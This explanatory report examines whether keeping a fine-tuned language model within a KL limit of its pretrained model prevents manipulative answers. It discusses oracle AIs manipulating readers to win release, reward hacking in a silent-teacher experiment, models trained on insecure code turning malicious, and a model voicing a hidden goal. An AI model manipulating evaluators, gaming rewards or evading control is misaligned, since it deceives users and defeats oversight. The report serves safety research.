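# Does keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its pretrained model prevent manipulative answers?

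## Background: fine-tuning under a KL limit, and the worry about question-answering AI

An oracle AI is a proposed AI system that can only answer questions. The idea appealed to writers on AI safety because such a system looks easier to control than one that acts in the world directly. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. An oracle could still affect the world by manipulating the people who read its answers and act on them.

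Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are question-answering systems too. Their developers take a language model trained to predict text and train it further on scores for its answers, often with a penalty on how far it moves from the original model. They usually measure this distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers disagree about whether keeping the divergence small resolves the worry about question-answering AI.

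### The oracle argument

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give the argument in a very bare form. They model the oracle as a reward-maximizing agent that receives a question and produces one output. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. The oracle affects the world only through its answers, but people read those answers and respond to them.
2. The oracle's reward depends on how they respond. Release from confinement brings the maximum reward, and every other outcome brings strictly less.
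3. Among all the outputs the oracle could produce, at least one would eventually lead to its release.
4. The oracle produces whichever output brings the highest reward. **(This step assumes an optimal policy.)**
5. Therefore the oracle produces the output that leads to its release.

A policy is a rule, usually a set of probabilities, for choosing an answer to each question. An optimal policy is one that no other policy outscores. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume an optimal policy, treating the oracle as arbitrarily superintelligent, because a safeguard that holds in the hardest case should also hold in easier ones. This is a reasonable way to test a safeguard, but it doesn't predict what a particular trained system will do.

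The argument also applies to a system trained for approval if a high score takes the place of release, but one premise then needs support. In the original, release beats every other outcome by assumption. With a real evaluator, somebody has to show that a misleading answer would score higher than the best honest one. There is a general reason to expect this at least sometimes: *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward tends to depend on what people do. "Incentive" here means that the behaviour would earn more reward, which doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

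Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that block the argument before step 4. Their counterfactual oracle gets reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system checks it instead, so influencing readers earns no reward. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, so it can't give the dangerous one. Both designs rule out many uses. A counterfactual oracle can handle only questions that a machine can later check, and a low-bandwidth oracle can't write an essay. Chat assistants give long, open-ended answers to people who read them, and evaluators often score those answers by reading them too. For such systems, a KL limit works against step 4 instead, by keeping the model too close to its pretrained version to reach the highest-scoring policy.

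### How developers make a chat assistant

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the standard procedure. They started from GPT-3, which is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions.

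In the first stage, instruction tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The difference between the numbers for two answers estimates the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other. A difference of 1.1 corresponds to odds of about three to one.

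The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the policy π was trained to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score and π_ref the reference model, the fixed model from which training measures distance. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. (They also tried an extra term that rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well.) The procedure worked: labelers preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

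The reference model in this procedure was the instruction-tuned model, not GPT-3 itself. In the summarization experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had measured distance from the pretrained model, but that is no longer the usual choice. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A policy can therefore be very close to its reference but some distance from the base model, because the penalty does not count how far the reference had already moved.

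Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, it keeps them within the range where the reward model's scores are valid, and in their experiments on writing style it kept the text coherent and on topic. The second reason is closest to the oracle worry. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives this reason. A policy that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use a KL penalty as of 2026.

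Without the KL penalty, the mathematics leads back to step 4. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or shares it among several texts if they tie. With the penalty, the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution, reweighted to favor higher-reward text.

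Unlike a penalty, a KL budget sets a fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to target a chosen KL value. In this report, "evaluator" means anyone or anything that scores answers in training: a person, a reward model, another language model or a program that checks a mathematical result.

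### What KL divergence measures

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

with the sum running over all possible answers. In words, it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a user asks whether a weak business plan is sound, and only two answers are possible, a candid one and a flattering one. The reference model gives the candid answer with probability 0.9 and the flattering one with probability 0.1. After training, the policy gives each with probability 0.5. Then

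KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.37 nats. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that practitioners call it one for convenience.

If the reference model never gives the flattering answer, the second term becomes 0.5 · ln(0.5/0), which is infinite. It stays infinite even if the policy flatters only once in a million answers, because any positive number times infinity is infinite. No finite reward can offset this penalty, and no finite KL limit allows it. Dropping an answer brings a much smaller penalty. With the original reference probabilities of 0.9 for the candid answer and 0.1 for the flattering one, a policy that always gives the candid answer has a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats.

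A reference model that gave every manipulative answer a probability of exactly zero would therefore work like the low-bandwidth oracle's list, because the fine-tuned model could not produce those answers under any finite KL limit.

### Exact and practical support

Language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. To choose each token (a word or piece of a word), a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and passes the scores through a softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token, and therefore every finite string of tokens, gets some probability. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with the proviso that the generation rules must permit the text.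 A model's exact support, the set of all answers to which it gives a probability above zero, therefore excludes almost nothing, and the infinite penalty almost never applies.

An answer can have a positive probability and still be so unlikely that it would almost never appear in practice. If each of 50 tokens in an answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Practical support is the set of answers likely enough to appear in a stated number of samples. An answer with probability s appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is about 63 percent for s = 0.001 and n = 1,000.

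The definition has to include the number of samples because training can produce answers that are too rare for a tester to find. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 samples contain no successes, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.00037, or one in 2,700, at 95 percent confidence. The same calculation applies to a search that finds no manipulative answers. Training can draw many more samples. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million prompt-and-answer pairs, enough for an answer with a steady probability of one in a million to appear about twice. Reinforcement learning of this kind can reward an answer directly only after the policy has produced it, so even two appearances may matter.

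### Manipulative answers and evaluator-steering answers

The oracle argument does not separate manipulation from rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine. Manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, and deception is a special case of it. The paper defines manipulation as deliberate, which raises the question of what a language model intends. Here, an answer is manipulative if it uses deception, flattery or pressure instead of good reasons to influence a person, whatever the model intends and whether or not the answer succeeds. In the paper's experiments with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how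 well it changed people's minds.

An evaluator-steering answer is one that scores well by affecting the evaluator's judgement instead of by being a better answer. Some cases have one property without the other:

- **Manipulative only.** An assistant tells a customer that anyone who loved their family would buy this insurance today. The labeler recognizes the pressure and gives the answer a low score.
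- **Evaluator-steering only.** Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize articles, and the models learned to copy whole sentences. Labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the summaries scored well because of a shortcut in the labelers' judgement, though nobody was deceived about the article.
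- **Both.** An assistant supports a wrong medical claim with an invented study. The labeler has no time to look it up, believes it, and scores the answer above an honest one that admits uncertainty.

The oracle argument predicts that training will find answers that manipulate the evaluator. Evidence that training finds answers that steer the evaluator does not yet show that those answers are manipulative. A model can also pick up manipulative habits from human text without any evaluator having rewarded them.

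### The question and three views of it

There are three views on whether keeping a fine-tuned model within a small KL divergence of its starting point prevents it from learning to give manipulative answers because they score well. The first is that such training mostly reweights answers the starting model already gives, so it never carries out the search for the best-scoring answer on which the oracle argument depends. The second, which Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) defend in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, is that a KL limit relative to a model that merely predicts text is not a reliable control on an advanced system, since behaviour its designers would consider bad may add very few nats to the divergence. The third is that current training moves models too far from their starting point for closeness to protect anyone, so the question's premise no longer holds.

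## The view that fine-tuning selects among existing behaviours

On the selection view, training raises the share of answers that evaluators like. Manipulation may become more common, but only in forms that the reference model already produces. The view rests partly on a theorem about the best policy under a KL penalty and partly on observations of how assistants generalize from their training. The clearest argument that selection can be safe comes from an older proposal called quantilization.

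### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for answer y. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ].

Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy has a simple form. The algebra takes four steps:

1. Take −β outside both sums: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − r(y)/β }.
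2. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the terms in braces combine: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].
3. The values of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) generally don't sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper probability distribution: **π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z**.
4. Substitute Z π\*(y) into step 2: J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π, so the policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π = π\*. The sum Z must be finite, which it is whenever the rewards have an upper limit. The optimal policy is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to one.

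It follows that an answer with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. For language models, whose probabilities are almost never exactly zero, the formula's effect on the odds between two answers matters more. Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b cancels Z:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( [ r(a) − r(b) ] / β ).

If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e, about 2.7. Two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference model. For example, if evaluators reward only correct arithmetic, flattering and plain answers that are equally correct keep their original proportions.

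Pure reward maximization trains a model to give only the top-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite cases in translation, summarization, story generation and dialogue where models lost fluency and variety. Even a perfect reward would not prevent it. They also cite generative distributional control, a method that brings a model close to a target distribution, is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, and achieves comparable results. They conclude that the standard procedure succeeds because it brings a model close to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Their evidence is about fluency and variety, so it bears on manipulation only indirectly.

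### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. The formula for π\* has the same structure, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the weight of the evidence from the reward.

Korbak and colleagues give an example in which r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that text y is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and with β = 1, π\* is exactly the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Fine-tuning then produces a prediction of what the reference model would write, given that it writes something inoffensive. This reading requires rewards no greater than zero, since a probability can't exceed one. Any reward with an upper limit can be shifted to meet this requirement, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves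 π\* unchanged.

A reward model trained on human rankings fits the same pattern, because differences between its scores estimate the log odds of preference. With β = 1, the new odds between two answers are the reference odds times the odds that a labeler prefers the first. A smaller β counts the same evidence repeatedly. At β = 0.02, the formula raises the preference odds to the fiftieth power, as though fifty labelers had independently chosen the same answer. A slight preference for a confident tone would then count as overwhelming evidence, so the update can be large even though it is Bayesian.

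In principle, a developer could sample from π\* without any training. They would shift the rewards so that none is above zero, draw an answer from the reference model, keep it with probability exp(r(y)/β), and otherwise discard it and draw again. The kept answers follow π\* exactly, and all of them come from the reference model. This is the most literal sense in which KL-penalized training selects among existing behaviours. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering and reinforcement learning as two ways to approximate a target distribution. They separate the choice of target from the quality of the approximation, and a developer can fail at either.

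A trained model may approximate π\* poorly, for example because no setting of the network's weights produces π\* or because training stops well before reaching it. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues (2022) found. The theorem identifies the best policy under the penalty, but showing how close a trained model comes to that policy requires further evidence.

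### Quantilization

Nothing so far shows that π\* is safe. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a kind of selection with a provable limit on harm. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose only goal is to win money on the stock market. If it maximizes winnings, nothing in its goal keeps it from accidentally causing a crash.

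A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D over possible actions, such as the trades that ordinary investors make. In *when to use quantilization*, a q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and returns a random one from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best one percent of what D would produce, and those actions keep the same relative probabilities as under D.

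Let Q(y) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action y, and let h(y) be the harm that y causes, which is zero or more. The proof takes two lines:

Q(y) ≤ D(y)/q for every y, since actions in the top fraction gain a factor of 1/q and all others drop to zero.

Σ Q(y) h(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(y) h(y), by multiplying both sides by h(y) and summing.

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution D. This bound doesn't depend on the utility ranking, so it holds however wrong the ranking is. Suppose evaluators give the most misleading answers the highest scores. If one in 100,000 answers from D is misleading, the chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives a misleading answer is still at most one in 1,000. Drawing n answers from D and keeping the highest-scoring one has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because an answer can be chosen only if it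 is among the n draws.

The bound is useful only if we know that D's average harm is so low that 1/q times as much would be acceptable. Reading a few hundred typical answers can't establish this, because the average also depends on rare answers, which may be very harmful. *When to use quantilization* gives one reason to start from human behaviour, which is that a teacher writing a reward function may forget some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The reward would then cover people's common errors, and the base distribution would keep their rare errors from becoming common.

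If a quantilizer picks each reply in a conversation separately, it can make each one up to 1/q times as likely. Over ten replies with q = 0.01, the probability of a particular conversation can rise by a factor of 10²⁰, which leaves little protection against a deception that develops over several turns. Ranking whole conversations restores the original bound of 1/q, but someone then has to score them.

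*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. For instance, a language model could predict the answers a careful expert would give, and a filter could keep the best of them. The base distribution is then the model's prediction of the expert, so trusting it means trusting both the expert and the prediction.

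KL-penalized training has a weaker guarantee of the same type. If the rewards span a range R, the formula for π\* implies that neither the probability of any answer nor the expected harm can rise by more than a factor of exp(R/β). When β is a tenth of R, this factor is about 22,000, so the reference model would have to be far safer than the base distribution of a typical quantilizer for the bound to be useful. A KL budget alone doesn't cap the increase for individual answers, because it limits only an average of log ratios.

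### The persona selection model

The formula for π\* applies to one prompt at a time. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding its answers to coding questions may also change its answers to medical ones. Predicting those changes from the selection view requires an account of how models generalize. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one in *The Persona Selection Model* and note that many others had discussed the idea earlier. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude.

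In Marks and colleagues' account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training then refines its picture of one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. The reasoning is again Bayesian, but the hypotheses are about who is speaking.

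Some of the best evidence comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that somebody who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious in general. When the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, training on essentially the same answers no longer causes the broader change. Their explanation accounts for this too, since writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice. If training merely made insecure code more likely, we wouldn't expect this difference.

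Studies of the networks' internal activity also support this view. Wang and colleagues (2025) examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow training. They found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour and also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' activity that separates the Assistant from other personas. The pretrained versions already had this direction, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may detect reused patterns more easily than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

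Marks and colleagues also report a case in which Claude Opus 4 received the opening words of a private thought about hiding a secret goal. The model completed the thought with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal. They think the model more likely drew on familiar stories about AI characters.

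Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and every goal belongs to a character. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. They also describe an intermediate possibility that is relevant to manipulation. If a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged, the network might learn a simple mechanism for switching to whichever persona holds a particular user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas had that goal.

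Fine-tuning could also mislead people by selecting a persona that answers sincerely. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can already simulate both Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could then simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be sincere, but it would still mislead people about what information the network contains.

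Some observations count against the strictest form of the view, on which fine-tuning only conditions a predictive model. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless problem about dice if a coin landed heads, or the task of writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. When the model continued it, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favored the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If the model were purely a predictor of text, the Assistant's preferences should not affect a coin flip in the user's message. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text. They also accept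 that later training creates some new internal features, which made up under one percent of the total in one study they cite.

They conclude that the strict view is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like their pretrained models. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they had not found that personas became a worse guide to behaviour that year. They see mixed evidence in studies of whether training teaches new capabilities or only draws out existing ones.

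### What selection would mean for an oracle

The oracle argument requires the system to produce the highest-reward output, however strange that output is. Suppose that some unprecedented form of manipulation would win over any evaluator. The optimal policy under a KL penalty prefers it to honest answers only if

reward advantage > β · log [ π_ref(honest answers) / π_ref(unprecedented manipulation) ],

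treating the rewards within each group as equal. If the reference model gives all such manipulation a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰ and usually answers honestly, the necessary advantage is about 345β. Scores that span ten points can't provide it unless β is below about 0.03. An oracle that maximized reward without a penalty would choose the manipulation for any advantage at all, even a thousandth of a point.

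Training is also very unlikely to find such an answer by chance, although it can approach a rare answer through a series of more common ones, each scoring a little better than the last. The inequality applies however training reaches the answer, so if the penalty stays in place and the unprecedented answer fails the inequality, the optimal policy will still favor honest answers.

The persona selection model leads to a similar conclusion by different reasoning. If the Assistant is a character built from humans and fictional characters, its dangerous behaviour should come from recognizable traits. Marks and colleagues mention ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. They also expect the network to represent deception by the Assistant much as it represents deception by people in its training text, which would give auditors something familiar to look for. Such an oracle might still deceive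 its readers, but probably in ways that people have used before.

This inference is narrower than the claim that closeness prevents manipulation. Human text contains plenty of flattery, and fine-tuning raises the probability of flattery that labelers enjoy by the same formula as accuracy that they enjoy. The inference also assumes that unprecedented manipulation is improbable under the reference model. This assumption isn't part of the theorem, though it is plausible for a model that closely imitates human authors. A model that can combine familiar techniques in new ways may give some unfamiliar manipulation a much higher probability than 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

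### Closeness as a goal or as a temporary aid

Korbak also presented the paper's argument on an online forum, where commenters disagreed about why staying close to the pretrained model matters. One agreed with much of the analysis but thought that staying close was "more of a hack" than a principle. This commenter thought developers should describe what they want more accurately and optimize for that. If they want ten varied answers, for instance, they should reward variety, since there is no particular reason to think that imitating web text is the best way to get it. The commenter still considered the KL penalty useful, because it keeps the policy trying different answers and gives the reward model time to adapt as the policy changes.

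Korbak replied that web text might be valuable in itself as a source of human knowledge, reasoning and values. If it already roughly matches what people want, training only has to adjust it, and the reward model only has to be accurate for text that resembles web text. A developer who doubts the reward model also has a Bayesian reason to keep a prior. Another commenter defended closeness more firmly, arguing that people may never be able to give good feedback on whether a complex answer is true, and that staying near existing text limits how far a policy can exploit their mistakes. The commenter added that, for a developer who wants a predictor, the penalty also makes it possible to interpret feedback as extracting a particular conditional prediction.

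Another objection was about systems that query a search engine or talk with a person. Their outputs affect what they observe next, so a developer may want the best decision at each point and not need a faithful distribution over texts. Korbak attributed this disagreement mostly to a philosophical difference over whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a model of text. For a decision-maker, closeness to the pretrained model might be useful only as a means to an end. For what he called "an oracle-type conversational AI", he suggested that closeness to human knowledge and inference might have inherent value. Current assistants often answer questions and take actions in the same conversation, so his distinction doesn't settle which standard to apply to them.

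The two sides were closer on existing practice. One commenter expected that, as long as training changes the policy only a little, any reasonable way of raising reward while controlling the change could work. Korbak agreed this was plausible, and pointed out that stopping training early or limiting the size of each update acts as an implicit KL penalty. The disagreement matters more as reward models improve. A developer who sees closeness as a temporary aid then has a reason to relax the penalty, and with a smaller β, an improbable answer needs less of a reward advantage to become common.

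## The view that a small KL distance guarantees little

The selection view depends on the reference model giving strange and harmful answers a very low probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful predictor of human behaviour can't always do this, because it has to assign some probability to people doing something new. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a different weakness that remains even when the harmful answers are extremely improbable. A policy can give such an answer so rarely that the average KL distance is tiny, and still receive an enormous reward. Both papers are about errors in the reward generally, and manipulating an evaluator is one way to exploit such errors.

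### Close to a model of people, but not to people

A developer may want a policy to behave as trusted people would, but can't measure its distance from those people directly, so they measure its distance from a model that imitates them. Imitation training makes KL(people ‖ model) small, and the KL penalty makes KL(policy ‖ model) small. The developer wants KL(policy ‖ people) to be small too, but Cohen and colleagues prove, using only two outcomes, that small values of the first two don't guarantee this. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which ordinary distances do. For example, two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other.

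Suppose trusted people never take a certain harmful action. The model has seen only a limited amount of their behaviour and gives the action a probability of 0.01, and the policy copies the model exactly. Then

KL(people ‖ model) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats

KL(policy ‖ model) = 0

KL(policy ‖ people) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/1) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0) = ∞.

Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number brings the model closer to people, but the policy's divergence from people stays infinite.

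An infinite divergence isn't necessarily a disaster, since this policy takes the harmful action only one time in a hundred. The danger depends on how easily a reward-maximizing policy could take that action more often.

### Why a cautious predictor leaves room for new behaviour

Cohen and colleagues study this distance for an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which assigns a weight to every computer program that might be producing the behaviour it observes. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The predictor observes trusted people for some time and then serves as the reference model for a reward-seeking agent.

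Let E be any event that has never happened before. One of their examples is reaching a point at which the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. The theorem states that once E happens, some policy can earn a reward as close to the maximum as desired while its KL divergence from the predictor, over the rest of the agent's life, stays below a fixed limit. The proof runs as follows:

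1. Take any program in the predictor's collection. Write a modified version that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with a reward above some target and follows it.
2. The modified program is longer by at most Δ bits, which is the length needed to describe the event, the reward function and the target, plus a small constant. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
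3. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions so far. No amount of past data can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights hasn't changed.
4. Summed over all programs, the modified versions hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. When E happens, the predictor gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.
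5. The log ratio between the policy and the predictor is therefore never more than Δ · ln 2, and neither is its average, the KL divergence.

(The theorem as printed divides Δ by log 2, which gives a looser limit than the proof does.)

If Δ were 100 bits, the limit would be 69 nats. A single 50-token answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰ adds 345 nats, so the KL distance for a lifetime of unfamiliar behaviour could be a fifth of that for one unfamiliar paragraph. Unprecedented manipulation may therefore not be extremely improbable under the reference model, because its probability depends on how short a description it has, and even a long text can have a short description.

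The amount of human data doesn't appear in the limit. With more data, more kinds of event have already happened, so the simplest new event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues show that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets. The agent can also wait, because KL divergence adds up step by step. If it imitates people until E happens, it still has its whole KL budget afterwards.

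If the KL budget is above the limit, the best policy within the budget earns a nearly maximal reward, so a slightly weaker form of step 4 of the oracle argument holds again. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the policy must do to earn that reward. Cohen and colleagues consider cases where the agent can earn it only by taking control of its own reward. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be an evaluator who gives top scores only to manipulative answers.

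No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and Cohen and colleagues call their reliance on it the main limitation of their negative results. They reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about models that come closer to it. But the predictor weights programs only by their length, not by how long they take to run. "Find the policy with the highest reward" is a short instruction that could require an astronomical amount of computation. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't assign probability to a policy it can't compute. The theorem is therefore more worrying for manipulation that is both easy to describe and easy to carry out, such as agreeing with everything a user believes. A plan built around one evaluator's psychology may be hard to describe and hard to carry out.

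### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether staying close to a real language model similarly allows simple behaviour. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available base model, to generate conversations between a teacher and a student. The policy wrote the teacher's lines, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The unmodified Mixtral was also the reference model from which KL distance was measured.

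They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a setting that worked. Once the policy found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They then built the limit into the network, giving the policy a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. They did three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

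The policies learned to say almost nothing. When the teacher's line was empty, the student's reply was often empty too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Two empty replies together scored as much as one delighted reply and used far fewer tokens. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the policy used much of its limit in the first few lines to switch to silence. Staying silent then added little KL, because the base model by then predicted more silence. The policy also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. A limit of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the policy only partly succeeded in keeping the student silent.

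GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, then compared pairs of transcripts. In each pair it usually preferred the one whose teacher had moved less far from the base model:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against base model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against base model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

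A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an outcome with a probability of about one in 22,000 nearly certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you", though they estimated this by judgement and didn't measure it. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict, which the two-outcome proof allows.

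Cohen and colleagues also retrained the policies on longer episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets. This lowered the average divergence per token, but the share of empty lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The divergence comes mainly from the switch in behaviour, and a longer episode leaves more time after it. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation, since behaviour can change completely even when the divergence per token is low.

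The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem concerns behaviour that has a short description because it is the best way to earn reward, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The student probably also made the strategy easier, because the researchers generated its lines at a very low temperature. At that setting, a model almost always chooses its most likely continuation, so a student that had fallen silent would tend to stay silent.

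The teacher's reward depended on how another speaker responded, so flattery might have raised it, but the policies instead exploited a flaw in how the scores added up, which is not manipulation. The experiment is evidence that a tight KL budget can allow a large and unwelcome change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the same budget would allow a policy to learn deception or pressure that the base model rarely produces.

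### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but measuring distance from a different kind of imitator. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages over its hypotheses about what people will do. The proposed "pessimistic" imitator keeps only the most credible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

Suppose two hypotheses about a human adviser remain. Under the first, the adviser answers candidly with probability 0.8 and misleadingly with probability 0.2. Under the second, the adviser is always candid. The pessimistic imitator gives the candid answer with probability 0.8, never gives the misleading one, and requests help from a person with probability 0.2.

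As long as the set contains the true description of the human, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. KL(policy ‖ human) is therefore no greater than KL(policy ‖ imitator), so any upper limit on the KL from the imitator also applies to the KL from the human. If the human would never take an action, a policy that meets a finite limit can't take it either. A large enough set will contain the true description with any desired probability below 1, provided the predictor considered that description. The probability that the imitator asks for help also approaches zero, because the cubes of that probability, summed over all time, have a finite total.

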